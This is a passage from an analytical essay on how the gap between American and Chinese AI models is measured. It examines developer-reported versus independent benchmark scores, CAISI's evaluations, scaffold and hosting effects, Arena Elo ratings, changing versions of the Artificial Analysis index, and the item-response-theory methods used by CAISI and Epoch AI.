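Despite these cases, the best direct evidence does not support the idea that Chinese developers overstate their results more than American ones do. In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) collected 194 cases in which a developer and an independent evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The size of this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. Donahue's project description gives a p-value of 0.13 and the front page of the project's site gives 0.29, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

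Epoch AI reached a similar result on GPQA Diamond alone. It reran the test on one model from each of eight developers, and none had published a score significantly different from Epoch's. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch measured 71.7%. Alibaba reported 71.1% for Qwen 3, and Epoch measured 70.7%. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Each of Epoch's figures has a standard error of two to three points, so this check would not detect a small exaggeration.

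A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two countries' developers are equally accurate, and Donahue's usable data covers only 15 benchmarks. The larger limit, which his methodology page acknowledges, is that the comparison can't detect training on the test, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well when someone else runs it. Donahue's and Epoch's results are therefore evidence about whether developers report scores honestly. The evidence that Chinese models are more tuned to public tests comes from Ihle's study, whose results have a mix of causes, and from Lambert's impression.

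### Checking a private test

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination and makes it harder for developers to tune their models to it. But outsiders can't rerun a secret test to check the results, as they can with an open benchmark, so they have to trust whoever runs it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a paper that argues for sealed exams, describes this trade-off.

That trust is harder to give when the tester is a government with a stake in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation but remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's announcement of its earlier DeepSeek evaluation gave some grounds for this suspicion. The headline included the phrase "Shortcomings and Risks", and the announcement listed adoption, which is not a matter of ability, among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged.

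CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop tests on which the Chinese model did well, but it could still have chosen kinds of test that were likely to favour American models. The DeepSeek score that CAISI reproduced, on GPQA Diamond, shows that the model was running properly for multiple-choice questions, but it is weak evidence about the long agentic tasks where V4 Pro fell behind.

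Other evidence counts in CAISI's favour. PortBench is the only one of the three decisive tests that outsiders cannot examine. Anyone can rerun CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-2 itself. A reader of Ihle's study noted that the foundation's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about 69% and 85%, compared with CAISI's 63% and 79%. CAISI averages the results differently, but it evidently did not inflate the American scores. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

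A second government has since taken part in one evaluation, when Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Britain is an American ally, so this may not reassure a sceptic in Beijing. The detailed description of PortBench that CAISI has promised would help, but publishing some old tasks after replacing them would help more.

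### Thinking time and token budgets

Two testers can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores. One cause is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Evaluators usually choose the highest level. CAISI did so for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Moonshot obtained all its published Kimi K3 results at the "max" setting, according to the model card. These scores measure the most a model can do but not the cost of the extra reasoning.

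The reasoning effort setting can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one hosting service never received it when requests came through the platform OpenRouter, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Agentic tests also need a limit on how much a model may read and write. CAISI sets this limit in weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, and each new token it reads counts as 0.23. Every token it reads, whether new or reread, adds another 0.02. For example, a model might write 100,000 tokens and read 400,000 new ones, but reread them so often that its total input is 10 million. It would use 100,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 392,000 weighted tokens, which is within CAISI's limits of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified and one million for PortBench.

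A fixed budget puts a model at a disadvantage if it needs more tokens to reach the same answer. scaling01 says that Kimi K3 still reasons less efficiently than the American models, so budgets probably widen the measured gap somewhat. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. A company paying for each token cares about the difference, while someone worried about a well-funded attacker may not.

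### The software around the model

In an agentic test, software called a scaffold or harness gives the model its instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-Bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The choice of scaffold matters most for weaker models, so it can change the gap as well as the scores.

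*JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Japanese financial certification exams, gives a more recent example. It includes runs of the same models with two general-purpose scaffolds, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, and with each developer's own software.

| Model | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
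| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro trails GPT-6 Astra by 5 points with Terminus-2, 12 with mini-SWE-agent and 4 when each model uses its developer's own software. It trails Claude Fable 5 by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent and leads it by one point in the last column, which is within the margin of error. The older Kimi K2.6 scores far lower with Moonshot's software, perhaps because the company built the current version for newer models. Astra's score barely changes, but it is so close to 100 that it has little room to rise.

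Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the developers' own products to find the most that AI can do. CAISI uses a standard scaffold, a simple agent from the public testing toolkit Inspect. This treats every model alike, but it may understate the ability of a model that works best in its developer's software. CAISI suspects that its scaffold, instructions and token budget are why it tends to get lower SWE-Bench Verified scores than other evaluators.

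Prompt wording alone can also change scores. For the mathematics tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. If only GLM-5.2's score had dropped that much, the model would have fallen from second of five on SMT 2025 to last. The choice of prompt therefore helped the Chinese model.

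### Reduced-precision copies and hosting

Testers of open-weight models also have to choose whose copy to test. Hosts often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory and money, which can make the model slightly worse. CAISI tested an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to customers. To check that the smaller copy wasn't much worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and on the mathematics test AIME 2026. This is mostly not a problem for Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit parameters.

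The host can affect a score more than the precision does. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through many hosting companies and found that every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Others rejected requests because of traffic limits, which Epoch counted as failures in this experiment. GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, fared noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Hosts fix such bugs over time, but evaluators want to publish in the first days after a release, when a Chinese model is most likely to run badly.

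Using the developer's own service would avoid most of these faults but would send private questions to the company under test. Ihle and colleagues, METR and Epoch AI therefore run open models through outside hosts when the questions are secret. Any loss of quality on those hosts makes Chinese models look further behind, especially on the private tests that best resist contamination. CAISI avoided the problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it rented, which takes more equipment than most independent testers have. Cloutier and colleagues also tried to run each open model with software and hardware from the time of its release.

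Testers can run closed American models only through the owner's service or a cloud provider's, so OpenAI or Anthropic may receive questions that testers take care to keep from DeepSeek.

### Safeguards

For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters their developers place around them. Those filters normally block some requests, especially about hacking, and a blocked request would count as a failure even if the model could do the task. CAISI left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, including the Chinese models.

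Testing with filters off is the right way to compare what the two countries can build, but it overstates the gap between what ordinary users can get from the models. GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The public version of GPT-5.5 has its filters on. When CAISI tested models as the public receives them, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given.

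## Human votes and weighted averages: Arena, Stanford and Artificial Analysis

Newspapers usually report the gap as a single number, which has to be calculated from thousands of results. Arena calculates its ratings from people's votes, and Stanford's claim that the gap has "effectively closed" is based on those ratings. Artificial Analysis averages benchmark scores using weights it chooses itself. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage reportedly comes from another average, the LiveBench ranking.

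### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where a user types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes under the Elo formula, which gives a model rated *d* points above another an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The formula also converts win rates into rating gaps. If users prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and A's rating is 400 × log10(1.5), or 70 points, higher. If they prefer B to model C in 55 of 100, B is 35 points above C. A is then 105 points above C and should win about 65 comparisons in 100, even if users have never compared the two directly. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without pairing each one with all the others.

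The method assumes that each model has one fixed strength. If voters actually preferred C to A, perhaps because they liked C's tone, no set of ratings would fit all three results, and Arena's ratings would be a compromise between them.

A model's margin of error shrinks as it collects more votes. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the 12 to 18 October rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's new Gemini 4 Argon at 1,525 points, plus or minus 9, from 4,892 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been collecting votes since February, had 1,504 points, plus or minus 3, from 79,415 votes.

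### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford HAI compared the best model from each country on Arena in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. Under the rating formula, the 39-point difference means users should prefer the American model about 56% of the time, with a tie counting as half a win for each.

The 2.7% is the 39-point gap divided by the Chinese score of 1,464. Dividing by the American score would give 2.6%. Stanford's report has the same ambiguity in its comparison of open and closed models, where a 49-point gap is given as 3.3% in the highlights and 3.4% in the main text.

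The choice of denominator matters much less than the choice of zero, which is arbitrary on an Elo scale. Taking 1,000 off both scores roughly triples Stanford's percentage:

| Ratings | Gap in points | Gap as a percentage of the Chinese score | Expected American win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published: 1,503 and 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Less 1,000: 503 and 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Plus 1,000: 2,503 and 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 56% |

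The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The 2.7% is not a difference in test scores, as the older figures are, so comparing them doesn't show how far the gap fell.

Stanford is at least right that a 56% win rate is a small lead. In the same data, four American companies were within 22 points of each other. OpenAI's best model trailed Anthropic's by 22 points, and ByteDance's trailed OpenAI's by only 17. If the US-China gap had effectively closed, so had the gap between most of the American companies, which fits Stanford's broader claim that the leading models are converging.

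The Arena gap looks much larger when converted into months. In the October rankings, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked 16th with 1,488 points, plus or minus 5. That was 37 points below Gemini 4 Argon, a gap of 2.5% by Stanford's method and an expected win rate of 55% for the American model. But Kimi K3 was also 16 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and that difference was well outside both models' margins of error. The American frontier had therefore passed Kimi K3's level at least eight months earlier.

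I would not put much weight on the eight months either. The best American score on Arena had risen by only 21 points since Opus 4.6, so each point corresponds to nearly 12 days. The 5-point margin of error on Kimi K3's rating alone could shift the estimate by about two months in either direction. The leading models score so close together on Arena that the same votes can support both "effectively closed" and "eight months behind".

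### What voters reward

Arena's October ratings also gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 the same score, 1,504 points, although Anthropic released Fable 5 four months after Opus 4.6. Tests of long, difficult tasks show a large difference over that period. On CAISI's PortBench, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 considers a close relative of Fable 5, scored 80%.

The most likely reason the gap looks small is that many of the comparisons don't test what separates the models. Most requests people type into a chat box are short, and both models handle them well, so users vote for the answer they like better. Few will check a long proof or run a large program before voting.

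Style accounts for some of what remains. A 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Stanford HAI, lists answer order, length and style as influences on votes that are unrelated to accuracy. Stanford used ratings with Arena's "style control" switched on, which estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect. It can't correct for a confident tone or for mistakes that voters don't notice.

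Singh and colleagues also criticise Arena for letting some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one that does best. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with the 9-point margin of error that Gemini 4 Argon had in October. If that margin is a 95% interval, the highest-scoring version will be rated about 7 points too high on average, until later votes gradually remove the advantage. Those 7 points are nearly a fifth of the gap Stanford measured.

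Developers also get unequal amounts of Arena's data, and the analysis found that training on more of it improves results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training to please Arena's voters. In 2025 Meta disputed complaints that it had used specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings. These problems could favour either country, depending on whose developers have made the most use of private testing and Arena's data.

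Stanford's report includes most of these warnings. It recommends treating Arena as a complement to other evidence, not as an absolute score, but then uses Arena alone for its headline about the US and China.

Arena runs separate rankings for different kinds of work, and IT之家 warns against comparing scores across them. On the coding ranking in October, Kimi K3 was 22 points behind Gemini 4 Argon, and their margins of error overlapped. Kimi K3 had led the web-development ranking in July, but by October Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,813 points there and the best Chinese model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had 1,674. With a 139-point gap, Claude should beat Qwen in about 69% of matchups.

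Which models lead also depends on the method. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index in late October but was not in the top ten of Arena's overall ranking. Gemini 4 Argon led Arena but was 8 points behind the leader on the index.

### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index replaces votes with test results. The current version, 5.0.1, averages nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis lists them in its methodology:

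| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for multi-week business projects | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Completes office workflows across several simulated apps | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
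| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out tasks by typing commands | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does the same for scientific research tasks | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts and avoids inventing them | 15% | Yes |
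| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level exam questions | 10% | No |

Sebastian Raschka shows the four category scores for Mistral Large 4, a French model: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Their average is 26.05, and the model's official score is 26.0. He warns that the calculated average won't always match the official score so closely, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating in the official score while the published rating can keep changing.

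The Elo problem also affects AA-Briefcase, whose Elo scores must be converted to a scale of 0 to 100 before they enter the average. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and multiplies by 100. With the ratings from July, Claude Fable 5's 1,574 becomes 53.7 and Kimi K3's 1,543 becomes 52.2. At a weight of 15%, the American model's lead contributes 0.23 points to the gap on the index. Without the subtraction of 500, that contribution would be the same, but both models' totals would be higher, so the gap would be smaller as a percentage. Percentage gaps on the index therefore depend slightly on which Elo score Artificial Analysis chose as zero.

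The choice of judges also matters for a comparison between countries. Language models grade much of the work, and Artificial Analysis uses several of them to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family of models. But the judges for AA-Briefcase are all American models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. There is no sign that this has a large effect, since Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on that test in July.

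The index is also mainly in English, with other languages scored separately. China Daily quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, saying that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. If he is right, the index leaves out some of their strengths.

### Nine versions in one year

Artificial Analysis went through nine numbered versions of the index in 2026. The table leaves out two small updates in September.

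| Version | Start | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | January | Added tests of office work, factual recall and physics; dropped three tests that leading models had nearly mastered |
| 4.1 | 16 June | Replaced three tests with harder versions or successors; gave more weight to agentic tasks |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | Changed the models that grade answers |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; dropped GPQA Diamond |
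| 4.3 | 7 September | Added AutomationBench-AA and a harder Terminal-Bench |
| 5.0 | 27 October | Added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded the physics test |

Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it, and added private tests to make the index harder to game. The share of the index that depends on private tasks or answers rose from 40% to 45% with version 4.3 and to 60% with version 5.0.

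The drawback is that a score means little without its version number. When version 4.0 arrived in January, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, according to VentureBeat. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5.0 in October with 58. Even the August update, which mostly changed the grading models, raised scores slightly.

Gaps between models can't be compared across versions 4.0 and 4.1 of the index, because the scores didn't all fall by the same number of points. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the version 4.0 rankings from 31 May, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61 and Kimi K2.6 at 54. Just over two weeks later, Artificial Analysis gave them 56 and 43 on version 4.1. The gap grew from 7 points to 13, or from 11% to 23% of the American model's score, although neither model had changed.

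Version 5.0 had a similar effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, at 46. Someone comparing the September index with the November one would have concluded that Chinese developers had fallen badly behind in a few weeks.

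The wider gap is to be expected if open models do worse on private tests, as Ihle and colleagues found. But version 5.0 also replaced easier tests with harder ones, which spreads out the leading models' scores whether or not anyone has trained on the old questions. The wider gap could therefore come from either cause or both.

Version 5.0 also can't yet be used to measure the lag in months, because that requires scores for older American models. Globaia, whose website charts AI progress since 2023, stopped using the index in November because version 5 covered only the newest models, and switched to Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 to track models over time on one scale. The Progress Index is better suited to measuring the lag, and the Intelligence Index to comparing models on the same day.

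### The argument over weights

The fullest criticism of the index comes from scaling01, who argues that nobody should choose the tests or their weights by hand. At the time, agentic tasks and coding made up 58% of the total, and the author describes the coding problems as short. A model that is good at those tasks can rank near the top despite being much weaker at mathematics, as Kimi K3 did. The author also points out that a weighted average ignores difficulty. If two tests have equal weights, five more points on one that most models pass count as much as five more on one that almost none pass.

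scaling01 adds that the abilities the index measures are easy for developers to see and to train for, and lists this among the possible reasons for fast Chinese progress on it.

In the same essay, scaling01 defends the index because it concentrates on economically useful work and so ranks models in roughly the order that users would. scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and leaves "Intelligence" out of its name. Artificial Analysis calls its index more useful for comparing models than any other metric. That could be true for a company choosing a model, but an average weighted towards office work and software is less useful to a government that wants to know how far China is from building a particular capability.

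Version 5.0 addresses only part of the criticism. Knowledge work and coding now make up half of the index, but Terminal-Bench-Science is also agentic, so agentic tasks still account for 60%. The tasks are at least longer now. On AA-Briefcase, for example, a model can take up to 500 steps.

The weights may also matter less than scaling01 suggests. Applying version 4.1's weights (34% for agentic work, 24% each for coding and science, and 18% for general ability) to Mistral Large 4's four category scores would raise its total from 26.0 to 27.2. Replacing some of the tests in June lowered Kimi K2.6's score by eleven points. The choice of tests therefore seems to have moved scores far more than the choice of weights, although one model is weak evidence and the categories don't match exactly between versions.

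### Where Bloomberg's 3% comes from

On 9 October 2026, China Daily reported that the gap between China's top models and their American rivals had narrowed to "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. It credited a Bloomberg Intelligence report and linked the narrowing to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September, but did not name the test used to measure the gap.

The Business Times' account of the same research identifies the 3% as the difference between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model on LiveBench, a public benchmark that marks answers against known solutions and changes its questions regularly to limit contamination. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* also mentions LiveBench when reporting Bloomberg's June figure, noting that Chinese models had taken two places in the ranking, but it does not say that the percentage comes from LiveBench. LiveBench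 is probably the source of both figures, though this is less certain for the June one.

Assuming the percentage is the difference between the two scores divided by the American score, it is easier to interpret than Stanford's. LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so a gap of 3% means that the Chinese model earned 3% fewer marks, for example 77.6 against the American model's 80. The percentage does not measure how much harder the missing marks were to earn, or how many months of work they represent.

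The figure also compares only two models on one benchmark, though in China Daily it is applied to "China's top artificial intelligence models". The newspaper notes that some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot scored above DeepSeek's on Artificial Analysis's tests. On Arena's overall ranking that month, the four leading Chinese models came from Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai, and DeepSeek's ranked below them.

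The article sets the 3% beside Stanford's 2.7%, which makes them look like two measurements that agree. The 3% is reportedly a difference in marks between DeepSeek and Anthropic models in the autumn, while the 2.7% is a ratio of Elo ratings between ByteDance and Anthropic models in March. The figures are close by coincidence. If Arena's scale had started 1,000 points lower, the 2.7% would have been 8.4%.

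## Item response theory: how Epoch and the US government estimate the lag

Weighted averages of test scores aren't comparable when the tests change, so nobody can yet use version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index to estimate how long the lag is. CAISI and Epoch AI avoid this problem with item response theory (IRT), a method from exam design that can compare students who took different exams. They use it to estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark task at the same time.

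### Abilities and difficulties

The data form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task, and each cell records whether the model solved the task. IRT gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns that difference into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher.

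A computer then searches for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits the grid. The calculation leaves out empty cells. A technical fault left CAISI without an ARC-AGI-2 result for GPT-5.4 mini, for example, but it could still estimate that model's ability from the other tests.

Models that share few tests can be compared through other models that took both sets of tests. CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight tests, only four of which appear in the table for DeepSeek V4 Pro five months later. Those four tests, and the models CAISI ran on both the old and the new tests, put the two sets of results on one scale.

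The method assumes that when a model has no score on a benchmark, the reason is unrelated to what the score would have been. This assumption fails if developers publish only their good results or testers stop running weak models on hard tests.

### CAISI's formula

CAISI uses the simplest version of IRT, which has one parameter for each task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

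where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. It then converts the abilities to an Elo scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so one unit of θ is about 174 points.

In the May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 had 1260 points (with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28), Claude Opus 4.6 had 999 (27), DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 (28) and GPT-5.4 mini had 749 (46). From those four numbers the formula gives each model's chance on a task of any difficulty:

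| Difficulty of the task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 88% |
| 800 | 93% | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| 1200 | 59% | 24% | 9% | 7% |

The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. On an easy task, their success rates would differ little.

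The test scores in CAISI's table mostly show much smaller ratios. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME-2025, so its odds there have no finite value, but on the other eight tests the ratio is at most about five. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 4.5 times DeepSeek's. The ratios are smaller partly because a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which both models always solve 30 and neither ever solves 20. On each of the other 50, DeepSeek has an even chance and GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek would score 55 and GPT-5.5 about 77, so GPT-5.5's overall odds would be less than three times DeepSeek's. CAISI's Elo gaps describe single tasks, so they look larger than gaps in test scores.

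### Which tests produce DeepSeek's score

CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. In the one-parameter version of item response theory, if two models attempt the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted total gets the higher ability estimate, regardless of which tasks it solved. Task difficulty affects their ranking only if they attempt different tasks.

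The weighted average is therefore a fair guide to what drives the result. CAISI's full analysis covers 16 benchmarks and 35 models, but on the nine tests in its published table, GPT-5.5 averages 83%, Opus 4.6 averages 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 63%. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only hacking test, so each gets a fifth of the weight. PortBench gets a tenth. These three tests account for 17.8 of the 20 points between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, and for all of DeepSeek's deficit against Opus 4.6, since DeepSeek is slightly ahead on the other six combined.

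DeepSeek's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an IRT estimate from a subset of the tasks. This is a standard use of IRT, and it works well if the difficulties of the other tasks are known from other models. Still, the score is partly estimated, and this test contributes more to the gap than any other, 7.8 of the 20 points.

### How CAISI gets to eight months

To turn the score into a lag, CAISI finds the American model whose score is closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. That model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, about eight and a half months before DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and says the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

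If GPT-5 also stands at about 800 points, the American frontier gained 460 points between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out the day before V4 Pro. That is 54 points a month, so CAISI's 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score equals about two weeks of progress either way. The margin covers luck on the tasks CAISI chose, but not the effect of choosing other tests, which is probably larger.

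The pace was also uneven. More than half of the 460 points came after Opus 4.6, in the eleven weeks before V4 Pro's release. Much of the gap was therefore very recent, though someone who saw only the Elo scores might think DeepSeek had been falling behind for most of a year.

The match with GPT-5 is less obvious than it looks. The four tests that CAISI's two tables share allow a direct comparison:

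| Test | GPT-5, December 2025 table | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek is ahead on all four. Unless CAISI has since rerun GPT-5 with different settings, GPT-5 must have done better on tests outside this list. ARC-AGI-2 is probably not one of them, since the discussion of Ihle's study implies that closed models first reached DeepSeek's score there in late 2025, after GPT-5 came out. That leaves PortBench and the hacking tests. In CAISI's December table, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench, an older hacking test, while the best Chinese model at the time solved 40%. So ARC-AGI-2 helps explain why DeepSeek trails the models of 2026, but DeepSeek's placement beside a model from August 2025 seems to depend on hacking and long programming tasks.

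### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag is 6.1 months. (The report's separate estimate for hacking puts the model closer to the frontier.)

CAISI used different tests for this estimate than for DeepSeek's eight months, so we can't conclude from the two figures that Chinese developers closed two months of the lag in two months. The fifteen benchmarks it lists for the July estimate leave out ARC-AGI-2 and include ExploitBench, on which V4 Pro has no score. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 alone from the weighted comparison above, and dividing its one-fifth weight among the other four domains, cuts DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5.5 from 20 points to 17.

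GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro also scored within about two points of each other on all seven non-hacking tests given to both, and V4 Pro was ahead on PortBench and one of the mathematics tests. GLM-5.2's clearest advantage was on the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it scored 39% to V4 Pro's estimated 32%. Yet their placements on the American timeline are four months apart. GLM-5.2 is probably a little better than V4 Pro, but I would not trust these figures to show by how many months.

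The July report explains more explicitly than the May one how CAISI draws its trend lines. The lines begin at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models started to reason before answering. The shaded band around each line contains every straight line that the data do not reject at the 95% level.

UK AISI and CAISI published the next assessment, of Kimi K3, in late July and updated it in August. It covers only hacking and gives no overall placement, because Moonshot's hosting limited what the testers could run. Kimi K3's estimate is based only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, and its interval is wider than those of the other models.

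Before 2026, CAISI did not express the gap in months. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, it reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model it tested. Its December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking listed percentages for each test. Neither report put old and new models on a common scale, so neither could show when American models had been at the same level.

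### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same logistic function but works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. The slope is needed because a benchmark is a bundle of tasks. If they range from very easy to very hard, scores rise slowly as models improve and the slope is shallow. If they are all about equally hard, scores shoot up once models reach that level. CAISI has no need for a slope of this kind, since it estimates a difficulty for every task.

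Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model has to gain about 13. At the American frontier's current pace of 14 points a year, this would take two and a half years for WeirdML and eleven months for ARC-AGI.

A test's slope affects how large a gap between countries looks in its scores. A steep test such as ARC-AGI separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of capability, so it stops being useful sooner as models improve. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K3 is 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5. The formula predicts that they score 72% and 80% on WeirdML, but 92% and 97% on ARC-AGI, where both are near the top. If two models were the same distance apart but their midpoint was 145.4, their scores would differ by about 10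 percentage points on WeirdML and 27 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. Epoch chooses benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and adds older ones, with scores from developers' reports, to place older models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the index leaves out Elo-type rankings because every score has to lie between 0 and 1, so Arena's ratings are not included.

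The fit itself weights the benchmarks, giving more influence to those that separate models well. It also estimates a noise level for each benchmark, so erratic tests count for less. The choice of benchmarks is still a kind of weighting. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, while hacking made up a fifth of CAISI's May score.

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A score of 99% shows that a model's ability is well above a benchmark's difficulty, but not by how much. Models that qualify keep all their scores, and the fit ignores benchmarks they never took.

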